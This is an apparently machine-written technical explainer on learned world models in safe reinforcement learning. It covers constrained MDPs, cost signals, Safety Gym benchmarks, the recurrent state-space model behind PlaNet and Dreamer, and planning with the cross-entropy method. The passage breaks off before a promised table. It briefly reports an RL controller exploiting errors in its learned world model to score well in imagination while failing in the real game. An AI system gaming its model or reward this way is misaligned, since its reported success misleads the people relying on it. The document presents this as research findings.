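# Learned world models in safe reinforcement learning

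## Background: reinforcement learning, safety constraints and models of the world

A world model is a learned model that predicts how observations, rewards or costs follow from actions. A robot can use one to predict the results of a series of movements before making any of them. This is why world models are used in safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error while trying to keep them out of harmful states. Every learned model leaves out some variables, and its usefulness for safety depends on which ones it keeps.

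### States, observations and beliefs

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing at its task. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and it learns by changing the policy to increase total reward. The state of the environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next. An observation may reveal all or only part of the state.

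The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an MDP with a delivery drone on a grid, where a south-west wind sometimes pushes the drone off course. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it into 5B, which contains a building. The transition function gives these probabilities for every cell and action.

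Real sensors rarely deliver the whole state. One camera frame shows where a car is and leaves open how fast it is moving. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations and a function $O(o|s')$, the probability of observing $o$ in state $s'$. The agent now has to act on its history of observations and actions, but it does not need to store all of it. The belief state, a probability distribution over states given that history, holds everything in the history that helps to predict the future. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief $b$ becomes

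$$b'(s') \propto O(o|s') \sum_s P(s'|s,a)\, b(s).$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition function, and the factor in front reweights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state. Suppose that, after the transition step but before the reweighting, the belief gives a 10% chance that a wall lies within a metre of the drone. A proximity sensor goes off 80% of the time when a wall is that near and 10% of the time when none is. If it goes off now, the chance of a wall rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. Whether the drone should fly on depends on this probability, which no single sensor reading provides.

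For camera images, nobody can write down $P$ and $O$ or sum over all states. Even when both are known, finding a good policy for a POMDP is hard and sometimes undecidable, as Könighofer and colleagues note. A recurrent state-space model learns a substitute for the belief state, called the latent state, which is a compact vector that a neural network updates at every step.

### Cost as a separate signal

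A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that marks unsafe states or actions. In the simplest version, it is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Keeping it separate avoids a problem with the alternative, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a benchmark for safe learning, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a separate cost, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the learning algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

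*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, which introduced the benchmark, adds that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one can leave the agent unable to learn anything. They also consider the objection that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. They reply that people can teach an agent costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and they conjecture that a cost for striking a person should apply whatever the robot is building. Such a cost does not help with a danger that nobody thought to include.

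### Three meanings of "safe"

The most common requirement is a limit on expected total cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions $C_i$, each with a budget $b_i$, and the problem is to find

$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C_i(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $J^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t]$ is the expected discounted reward under policy $\pi$ and $J^C_i(\pi)$ is the same sum with the cost $C_i$ in place of the reward. Ray and colleagues call this the de facto standard of the field. The budget applies to an average over many episodes, so a bad episode can hide behind several good ones.

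A different requirement bounds the probability of a violation, meaning a time step at which the safety specification does not hold:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation within } n \text{ steps}) \le \delta.$$

The horizon $n$ needs to be finite because risk accumulates with each step. A risk of 0.1% per step adds up to 63% over 1,000 steps and to near certainty over 10,000, so almost no policy would pass with an unlimited horizon. Könighofer and colleagues suggest taking $n$ from the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

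Absolute safety means that the agent never violates a safety constraint. In Könighofer and colleagues' version, an action is safe only if the agent can afterwards stay in safe states whatever the environment does. An unlikely event, such as a freak gust of wind, then counts as much as a likely one, which may rule out nearly every useful action. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists planetary exploration and healthcare as areas where researchers still want a constraint to hold at every step, including during training.

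A policy can meet a budget on expected cost but exceed a limit on the probability of a violation, or the reverse. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1 without discounting, the budget is 25, and the probability of any violation in an episode must be at most 5%. A policy that cuts across the corner of a hazard in every episode, spending 20 steps inside, has an expected cost of 20, which is within budget, but a 100% probability of a violation. A policy that avoids hazards in 97 of 100 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps in one in the other three has a 3% probability of a violation, which is within the limit, but its expected cost of 30 exceeds the budget.

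A sufficiently tight budget implies a probability bound. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so an expected cost of 0.05 per episode guarantees the 5% in the example. That is 500 times stricter than a budget of 25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind, which holds exactly without discounting and, with discounting, up to an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A policy can still meet the probability bound while exceeding this tight budget, as the policy with the 3% risk does. According to *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), a high probability of safety averaged over time steps is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout.

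The average also doesn't show how much damage varies between episodes. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. Under a limit $c$ on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. For $c = 5$, it does no damage in one episode out of six and more than ten units in about one out of seven. If the limit of 5 must hold with certainty, the optimal policy does exactly five units of damage in every episode.

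### Errors in the world and errors in a model

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its actions, so it can cause harm while it trains. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit someone nearby. A barrier around the arm solves that problem, but a car learning to drive in traffic can't be separated from people in the same way. Most successes of reinforcement learning have come from simulators, where a crash does no harm. Ray and colleagues expect that good simulators will often be unavailable for tasks that involve people or very complex systems, and that training will move into the real world.

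In their experiments, they trained the simpler simulated robots for 10 million steps. By their measure, a run roughly satisfies the constraint throughout training if 2.5% of its steps are unsafe, so a run can pass with 250,000 unsafe steps.

These were model-free methods, which adjust the policy, or estimates of future reward and cost, directly from experience without learning how actions change the world. Ray and colleagues see a basic limit in this approach, because a model-free learner that stores no past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Model-based methods use recorded experience to learn a transition function $P_\phi$, with learned parameters $\phi$, and then generate imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states predicted without new observations. An imagined collision damages nothing, and the model can generate many of them from a few recorded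 collisions.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, write the constrained problem in this form:

$$\max_\pi J^R_\phi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C_\phi(\pi) \le b,$$

in which the subscript $\phi$ means that the next states come from the model. The difficulty sits in that subscript. If the model puts a hazard in the wrong place, or has no variable for it at all, a policy can satisfy the constraint on $J^C_\phi$ and break the one on $J^C$, which is the one that matters.

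*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) showed both the promise and the danger of training an agent inside a learned model. It used an architecture that Schmidhuber had proposed in 1990. One network compressed each video frame into a short vector, another predicted the next vector, and a very small controller chose the actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ha and Schmidhuber were the first to make learning inside a model's compact predictions work at scale from pixels. In a Doom task in which the agent dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the model. The controller then survived about 1,100 steps on average in the actual game, where 750 counts as solving the task.

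That result depended on how much randomness they put into the model's predictions. With very little, the monsters in the model stopped shooting. The controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 survived by a policy that acts at random. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but too much made it too hard to learn in. Ha and Schmidhuber compared the settings by the controllers' scores in the real game, which is harmless in Doom, but a similar test on a road could be dangerous.

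### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on world models in safe reinforcement learning comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. In Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, a robot on a cluttered floor has to reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press the highlighted button among several (Button), or push a box to a target (Push). There are three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The things to avoid include hazards, which are circles on the ground that offer no resistance; vases, which are fragile blocks; pillars, which are fixed obstacles; and gremlins, which move on their own. Avoiding a hazard requires a model of little more than the circle's position and the robot's motion, but avoiding a gremlin also requires predicting where it is going.

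By default, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Difficulty runs from level 0, which has no hazards, to level 2, which is dense with obstacles. In the published experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit on expected cost is 25. An agent can therefore average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still count as "safe". A good score gives little information about how likely the agent is to complete an episode without any violation.

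Reward and safety conflict in these tasks. Ray and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm that ignores cost, with a Lagrangian version that increases the penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit. Averaged over the 18 tasks with constraints, the Lagrangian version removed about 97% of PPO's excess cost but kept only 24% of its reward, and with the walking robot it kept essentially none.

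In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after support ended for a software library it relied on. They added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), further tasks such as running under a speed limit, settings with several agents, and more realistic scenes for agents that see only through a camera. They also ran eight constrained model-free algorithms on the single-robot tasks. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, the best algorithm that stayed within the cost limit earned 72% of PPO's reward. On the Button task with the Car robot, where PPO overshot the limit sixteenfold, none of the eight earned more than 8% of PPO's reward, and the two that stayed within the limit earned almost none.

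The form of the observation changes what an agent must learn. In the standard versions, the agent reads simulated lidar, a set of distance sensors that each respond to one kind of object, so hazards are already labelled. In the camera versions, it has to work out from pixels what is a hazard and how far away it is. Huang and colleagues tested their world-model agent on both.

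## How a recurrent state-space model learns compact dynamics

A camera gives an agent thousands of numbers at every step, and few of them matter for what happens next. A recurrent state-space model (RSSM) compresses these numbers into a latent state of a few hundred and learns how actions change that state. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the RSSM for PlaNet, an agent that learned to control simulated robots from images alone. Each image was 64 pixels square with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers, while PlaNet's latent state had 230. The first three versions of Dreamer, the family of agents that followed, kept this design.

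### The parts of the model

The latent state has a deterministic part $h_t$, which carries memory from step to step, and a stochastic part $s_t$, which the model draws at random from a distribution. Five neural networks make up the model:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Recurrent update:} \quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{Prior:} \quad & s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{Posterior:} \quad & s_t \sim q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
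\text{Observation head:} \quad & o_t \sim p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t) \\
\text{Reward head:} \quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t)
\end{aligned}$$

In PlaNet, $f$ is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) of size 200, a standard network for sequences that learns how much of its old contents to overwrite at each step. The stochastic part has 30 components. The prior and the posterior each give every component a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. (Papers on Dreamer write $z_t$ for the stochastic part and often use $s_t$ for the two parts together.)

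The prior and posterior correspond to the two stages of the belief update in a POMDP. The recurrent update and the prior predict the next latent state, and the posterior corrects that prediction using the new image. Hafner and colleagues compare the model to a non-linear version of the Kalman filter, the classical method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The designer of a Kalman filter writes down the equations of motion, whereas an RSSM has to learn both the equations and which variables they should describe.

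### One step with an image, one step without

Suppose a Safety Gym robot is driving forward while a gremlin crosses its path from right to left. The recurrent update takes the previous latent state and the action "forward" and computes $h_t$. From $h_t$ alone, the prior gives a distribution over $s_t$. If training has gone well, this distribution amounts to a forecast that the gremlin will be somewhat closer and further left, with some spread because it may turn. A convolutional network then reduces the new camera image to a short vector, and the posterior combines this vector with $h_t$ into a new distribution, usually a narrower one. The model draws $s_t$ from the posterior. From $h_t$ and $s_t$, the observation head reconstructs the image and the reward head predicts the reward, and training compares both with the recorded image and reward. The gremlin's position may be spread over many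 components of $s_t$.

An imagined step also starts with the recurrent update and the prior. There is no image, so the model draws $s_t$ from the prior. The reward head predicts the reward, and $(h_t, s_t)$ goes back into $f$ with the next action. Repeating this gives an imagined rollout. Imagination takes little compute because the model doesn't need to run the observation head. DreamerV2 ran 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor. Over a training run, it learned from 468 billion imagined states and only 50 million real images.

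Information from an image can reach the memory $h_t$ only through the sampled $s_t$. Hafner and colleagues designed the model this way because, if the image also fed directly into $h_t$, the observation head could copy it from there without using $s_t$.

### The training objective

The latent states have no labels, so the model has to learn from recorded images, actions and rewards. Training aims to make the recorded images as probable as possible, given the actions. That probability is an average over every latent sequence that might have produced the images, which is too complex to compute exactly for a neural network. Training therefore maximises a variational bound, which is a lower bound on the probability's logarithm.

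To derive the bound, multiply and divide by the posterior. This turns the average over all latent sequences into an average over those that the posterior considers plausible:

$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \ln \mathbb{E}_q\left[\prod_t \frac{p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)\, p(s_t \mid h_t)}{q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)}\right].$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside turns the product into a sum:

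$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \ge \sum_t \Big( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(s_t \mid h_t)]\big]}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler term}} \Big).$$

Rewards add a term of the same form as the reconstruction term, with $r_t$ in place of $o_t$.

The reconstruction term is high when the observation head can accurately reconstruct the image from the latent state. PlaNet models each pixel value as normally distributed with a variance of 1, so raising this term means lowering the squared error summed over all pixels. Training to raise the term makes the latent state keep the information the observation head needs.

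The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q \| p] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q - \ln p]$, measures how much a distribution $q$ differs from a distribution $p$, and is zero when the two are the same. In the bound, it trains the prior to predict the posterior without seeing the image. It also discourages the posterior from recording details that the prior could not predict. Without the KL term, the posterior could use an arbitrary code for each image, which the prior would never learn to predict. Imagined rollouts, which rely on the prior alone, would then produce latent states from which the heads could not make useful predictions.

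For one component with normal distributions, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the prior is $N(0, 1)$ and the posterior is $N(1, 0.5^2)$, the divergence is $\ln 2 + 1.25/2 - 0.5$, or about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The shift in the mean accounts for 0.50 of this and the narrower spread for 0.32. With a prior of $N(0, 0.5^2)$, which has the same mean but a narrower spread, the divergence would be 2 nats. A wide prior therefore keeps the divergence lower when the next state is hard to predict.

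The trade-off between the reconstruction and divergence terms determines what the latent state keeps. Recording a detail lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss, now or later, by more nats than it adds to the divergence.

### Why the state needs both parts

A model with only a stochastic part tends to lose information over time because it samples its state at every step. Suppose one component stores the position of a cart that has moved out of the picture, and each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The model could in theory learn to set that component's noise to zero, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution. The deterministic part lets a value pass from step to step unchanged.

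A model with only a deterministic part predicts one future for each sequence of actions. If the gremlin turns left half the time and right half the time, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is an average of the two images, with a faint gremlin on each side. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner that scores thousands of action sequences, each on a single forecast, tends to choose those whose forecasts are too optimistic. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited such errors in the Doom task when their model had too little randomness.

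PlaNet's experiments support both points. Hafner and colleagues trained agents on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each, and compared the RSSM with a purely deterministic GRU and a purely stochastic state-space model. The deterministic and stochastic parts both mattered on all six tasks, but the stochastic part mattered more, and the agent did not learn without it. They suggest that the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full starting state, and that the noise may also add a safety margin by favouring action sequences that tolerate disturbances. They published learning curves but no final scores for the two reduced models. The table gives scores, out of a maximum of 1,000, for the full model, for D4PG, a strong model-free algorithm that also learned from images, and for the same kind of planner using the true simulator instead of the learned model.

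| Task | PlaNet (1,000 episodes) | D4PG (100,000 episodes) | Planner with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 967 | 964 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Ball in cup | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

With the learned model instead of the true simulator, the planner loses few or no points on cartpole, cheetah and walker, but more than 120 points each on reacher and finger spin. In cartpole, the cart can move out of the image, so scoring well requires memory.

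Hafner and colleagues also tested what the latent state contained by freezing a trained model and training small networks to predict the simulator's true positions and velocities from its latent states. The predictions stayed accurate over imagined rollouts longer than the planner's 12-step horizon. The latent state had therefore kept most of the physical variables, although the model's training had not used them as labels. The scenes showed one robot against a plain background, where nearly everything that moves matters for the task and takes up a large part of the image.

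Some of the gap between the three models may come from how easily each one trains, which weakens the comparison. The reduced models improved when the researchers replaced their activation function with a smoother one, while the choice of function made little difference to the RSSM.

### Latent overshooting

The variational bound trains the prior to predict one step ahead from a latent state updated with real images, but planning requires predictions many steps ahead without images. A perfect one-step model would also be perfect over many steps, but real networks make errors, and the best one-step model of limited size is generally not the best multi-step model.

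Hafner and colleagues proposed latent overshooting to close this gap. The method takes the posterior at step $t-d$, rolls the model forward to step $t$ without images, and compares the resulting prior with the posterior that did receive the image at step $t$. It does this for every distance $d$ up to a maximum $D$, and replaces the single KL term with the average

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \beta_d\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}) \,\|\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})]\big],$$

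where $s_{t-1}$ comes from a rollout that started at step $t-d$, the weights $\beta_d$ set the importance of each distance, and the notation omits the actions. For distances above 1, the comparison adjusts only the prior, so the better-informed posterior does not drift towards a poor long-range guess. All comparisons take place between latent states, which saves the expense of generating an image for every distance.

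Latent overshooting slightly lowered the RSSM's scores, although it substantially improved a different model that used separate recurrent networks for encoding and decoding. The final PlaNet agent did not use it, so the RSSM's prior is never trained directly on predictions as long as those a planner or shield relies on. The RSSM's long rollouts were accurate enough for PlaNet's tasks, but the training objective does not guarantee the same accuracy on other tasks.

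### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

The first Dreamer kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the planner with a policy trained on imagined rollouts. The next two versions changed the world model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presented DreamerV2, which reached human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games.

Atari games can change abruptly, as when an enemy disappears or the player walks into a new room. A normal distribution has only one peak, so when two very different outcomes are possible, it spreads its probability around a point between them. DreamerV2 replaces the 30 normal components with 32 categorical variables, each of which takes one of 32 values, so the prior can give half its probability to each outcome. Sampling a discrete value has no gradient, so DreamerV2 trains with the gradient of the probabilities instead, a trick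 called straight-through gradients. The categorical version did better on 42 of the 55 games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5. Hafner and colleagues say that they do not know why it helps. Their four hypotheses include that categorical variables fit several possible outcomes better and that they are easier to train.

DreamerV2 also changed the KL term. Early in training the prior is poor, and the easiest way to reduce the divergence is to make the posterior equally vague, which throws away information from the image. KL balancing counters this by splitting the term in two:

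$$0.8\,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p] + 0.2\,\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)].$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as a constant. The larger part of the KL loss moves the prior towards the posterior, and the smaller part moves the posterior towards the prior. KL balancing improved scores on 44 games and lowered them on 6.

DreamerV2 still needed a different weight on the KL term for Atari than for robot control. Detailed 3D scenes call for a strong KL term, which strips out irrelevant detail, but in a simple game a single pixel may matter and a strong term can erase it. With DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, aimed for one configuration that works everywhere, and they used it on more than 150 tasks. Its loss is

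$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \| p]) + 0.1 \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \| \mathrm{sg}(p)]),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ covers the observation, the reward and a flag for whether the episode continues. The $\max$ operations implement "free bits": once a divergence falls below 1 nat, its term stops having any effect on training. If the 0.82 nats in the example above were the divergence of the whole latent state, training would ignore it and work on the predictions. This prevents a degenerate solution in which the latent state holds no information and is therefore trivial to predict. PlaNet already had an allowance of 3 free nats, and DreamerV3 combined the idea with KL balancing.

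DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable. Each variable has 32 values, so no value can have a probability below about 0.0003, and an unexpected image cannot make the KL divergence arbitrarily large.

The remaining changes deal with scale. Rewards may be around 0.01 in one task and 1,000 in another, and a squared error on large targets can make training diverge. DreamerV3 compresses vector observations with the function

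$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x| + 1),$$

which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and turns 1,000 into 6.9. This is not enough for a random target. If a reward is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the average of the compressed values is 2.3, which converts back to about 9, far below the true mean of 50. The same thing would happen to a cost that is usually zero and occasionally large.

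DreamerV3 therefore uses two-hot targets for rewards and long-term values. The network outputs probabilities over a set of bins and predicts the probability-weighted average of their positions. Each training target splits its weight between the two nearest bins. With bins at 0 and 10, for example, a target of 7 puts 0.3 on the lower bin and 0.7 on the upper one. In the example with the random reward, the network can put half its probability near 0 and half near 100 and still predict the correct average. Large targets also no longer produce large training steps, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.

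Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that KL balancing and free bits mattered most. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

### Models without the recurrent core or the decoder

The recurrent network has to compress the whole past into a fixed-size vector, whereas a transformer can access earlier steps directly. *TransDreamer* (2022) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, using a posterior that depends only on the current image and a prior that depends on all earlier latent states and actions. Other world models use structured state-space layers, which are sequence layers designed for long-range memory. Recurrent models are still used too. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with the recurrent model DreamerV3, the transformer-based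 TWISTER and the state-space model R2I.

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), departs much further from the original. It combines a tokenizer, which compresses video frames, with a transformer that predicts the compressed frames, and has 2 billion parameters in total. To predict a frame, the transformer starts from random noise and refines it in four passes, so different noise can lead to different futures. Earlier models of this type needed 64 passes or more, but a training method called shortcut forcing teaches the transformer to take larger steps. The model runs in real time on one graphics processor.

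Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. A person then tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. A policy trained only inside the model obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 episodes of the real game and a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recorded data. Hafner and colleagues see this as a route to training robots without running half-trained policies on them.

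The policy was learned from recordings of successful play, but the dynamics were learned only from a uniform sample, because a model trained on successes would predict success too often. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds of video, so anything that left the picture earlier has no influence on its predictions. An RSSM has no such cut-off, but it is not guaranteed to remember an object that has left the picture.

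Other researchers have dropped the decoder, the part that redraws the image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the vector that an encoder will compute from the next image, so it uses no capacity to reproduce details such as individual leaves and shadows. This can also make planning much faster. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA for robots, plans an action in about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated video.

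Without a decoder, an encoder can make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same vector, as *Delta-JEPA* (2026) points out. Most of the design work goes into preventing this. *LeWorldModel* (2026) requires the vectors to follow a normal distribution across the data, so they cannot all be the same. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar constraint and trains a policy together with the dynamics.

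Several models keep the RSSM and remove only its decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) matches a projection of the latent state to the encoder's vector for the current image. NE-Dreamer, from *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), predicts the vector for the next image. With the same computing budget, it outscored DreamerV3 on four tasks set in rooms. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports that reconstruction has to be replaced with something else, because the KL term alone does not produce a good model.

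JEPAs have two disadvantages for safety. They produce no images, so a person cannot look at an imagined rollout to check whether the obstacle is still there. Most are also deterministic, according to *VJEPA* (2026), and a deterministic model can predict only one future for the gremlin. VJEPA adds a distribution over future latent states, but according to the survey, it has so far been evaluated only through theoretical analysis and toy experiments. PlaNet could not learn with deterministic dynamics, but TD-MPC2, which also uses them, performs about as well as DreamerV3 on robot tasks with vector observations.

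### What the objective rewards

The RSSM is trained to reconstruct the image, predict the reward (and, in later versions, the end of the episode), and keep its latent state predictable. Its objective has no term for danger, so the latent state represents a hazard only if doing so helps with one of these tasks.

The image term dominates PlaNet's objective. An error of 1 in the predicted reward adds half a nat to the loss. Leaving out a distant obstacle that covers two by two pixels adds 6 nats per image if each of the 12 colour values is wrong by the full range from 0 to 1. Shading the whole image wrongly by 0.05, which a person would hardly notice, adds about 15 nats.

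Experiments confirm that the latent state learns mostly from reconstructing images. Hafner and colleagues stopped the latent state of DreamerV2 from learning from the image error in one version and the reward error in another. Scores fell on 51 of 55 games without the image error, while removing the reward error lowered scores on 22, raised them on 15 and left the rest about the same. DreamerV3 also depends mainly on reconstruction.

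Training a model to predict images as well as rewards has an advantage, because images contain much that the reward leaves out. In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) compared four designs that predict images and rewards with one that predicts only rewards. They trained all five on the same recorded data for seven control tasks, so no design could benefit from better exploration. On the cheetah task, the reward-only model scored 217 and the best image-predicting model scored 503. On cartpole balancing, the scores were 415 and 979. On two tasks, reacher and ball-in-cup, the reward-only model did about as well as the others. A model trained to predict whole images may also pick up safety-relevant variables that nobody thought to specify.

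The decoder's squared error weights objects by their size and contrast, regardless of how much harm they can do. DreamerV2 did markedly worse than model-free agents on one game, Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball takes up a single pixel. Removing the decoder removes the bias towards large objects, but it doesn't make the model more likely to represent dangerous ones.

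Reward prediction also does little to teach an RSSM where hazards are. Safety Gym hazards neither lower the reward nor slow the robot, so an unmodified RSSM learns their locations only because they appear in the images it is trained to reconstruct.

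## Planning and learning from predicted futures

An agent can use a world model's predictions in two ways. In online planning, it tries many action sequences in the model at every decision and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. In background planning, it trains a policy on imagined rollouts ahead of time and then acts using the policy alone. PlaNet plans online, and Dreamer trains in the background. Both maximize only reward, and methods that also limit costs build on these two procedures.

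### Searching for actions with the cross-entropy method

PlaNet is now mostly of historical interest, but later planners still follow its basic scheme. It has no policy network and instead searches for a good action sequence each time it has to act, using the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM starts with a broad random distribution over action sequences and narrows it towards those with high predicted reward. Hafner and colleagues chose CEM because it is robust and solved all their tasks when they gave it the true dynamics.

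The distribution has a separate mean and spread for every component of every future action. All the means start at 0 and all the spreads at 1. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from the distribution.
2. Roll each sequence forward through the model, starting from the current latent state.
3. Add up the rewards that the reward head predicts along each rollout.
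4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals and fit the distribution to them.

The fit in the last step uses

$$\mu_\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_\tau^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma_\tau = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|a_\tau^{(k)} - \mu_\tau\big|,$$

where $K = 100$ and $a_\tau^{(k)}$ is the action at time $\tau$ in the $k$-th of the best sequences. Suppose a robot steers with a number between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and its goal lies ahead on the right. The first round tries steering values all over the range. If the best 100 sequences begin with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3, about two thirds of the next round's sequences begin with a value between 0.2 and 0.8. After ten rounds, PlaNet takes the mean for the first action and executes it.

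The agent executes only the first action of its plan, then receives a new image, updates its latent state and runs the whole search again. This scheme is called model-predictive control (MPC). A poor forecast of the twelfth step does limited damage, because the agent will replan many times before it gets there. PlaNet also discards the distribution it has just fitted and restarts each search from means of 0, so that the search does not get stuck near its previous plan.

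The search takes a lot of computation. Each decision uses 10 rounds of 1,000 sequences, each 12 steps long, for a total of 120,000 latent steps. PlaNet repeats each action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task. On the cheetah task it uses four, so an episode of 1,000 simulator steps needs 250 decisions and 30 million latent steps. This is practical only because PlaNet doesn't have to generate images for the steps it imagines.

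PlaNet runs only one rollout for each action sequence, although the model's predictions vary randomly between rollouts. Hafner and colleagues found one rollout sufficient and preferred to use the computing time to evaluate more sequences. However, the search can then miss unlikely outcomes. If a sequence leads to a fall one time in ten, its only rollout will show no fall nine times in ten, and keeping the 100 sequences with the highest total predicted reward favours those whose rollouts happened to go well.

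A longer horizon can give worse plans. Hafner and colleagues tested different planner settings on the cheetah task with the true simulator, and the score ranged from 132 to 837. A horizon of 6 steps was too short, and the best was about 8. Much longer horizons lowered the score because the search had to cover more possibilities with the same number of samples. Babaeizadeh and colleagues point out that a planner with a short horizon may not be optimal even when its predictions are perfect, particularly if the reward is rare and far away. When they ran CEM with several learned models and with the true simulator, a learned model sometimes scored higher than the simulator, for example on cartpole balancing.

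### PlaNet's results on six control tasks

The table compares PlaNet's scores with those of A3C, a model-free algorithm that learned from the robots' joint positions and velocities, so it did not have to interpret images. A3C and D4PG each trained for 100,000 episodes, while PlaNet trained for 1,000. The last column gives an estimate of how many times more episodes D4PG needed to match PlaNet's final score.

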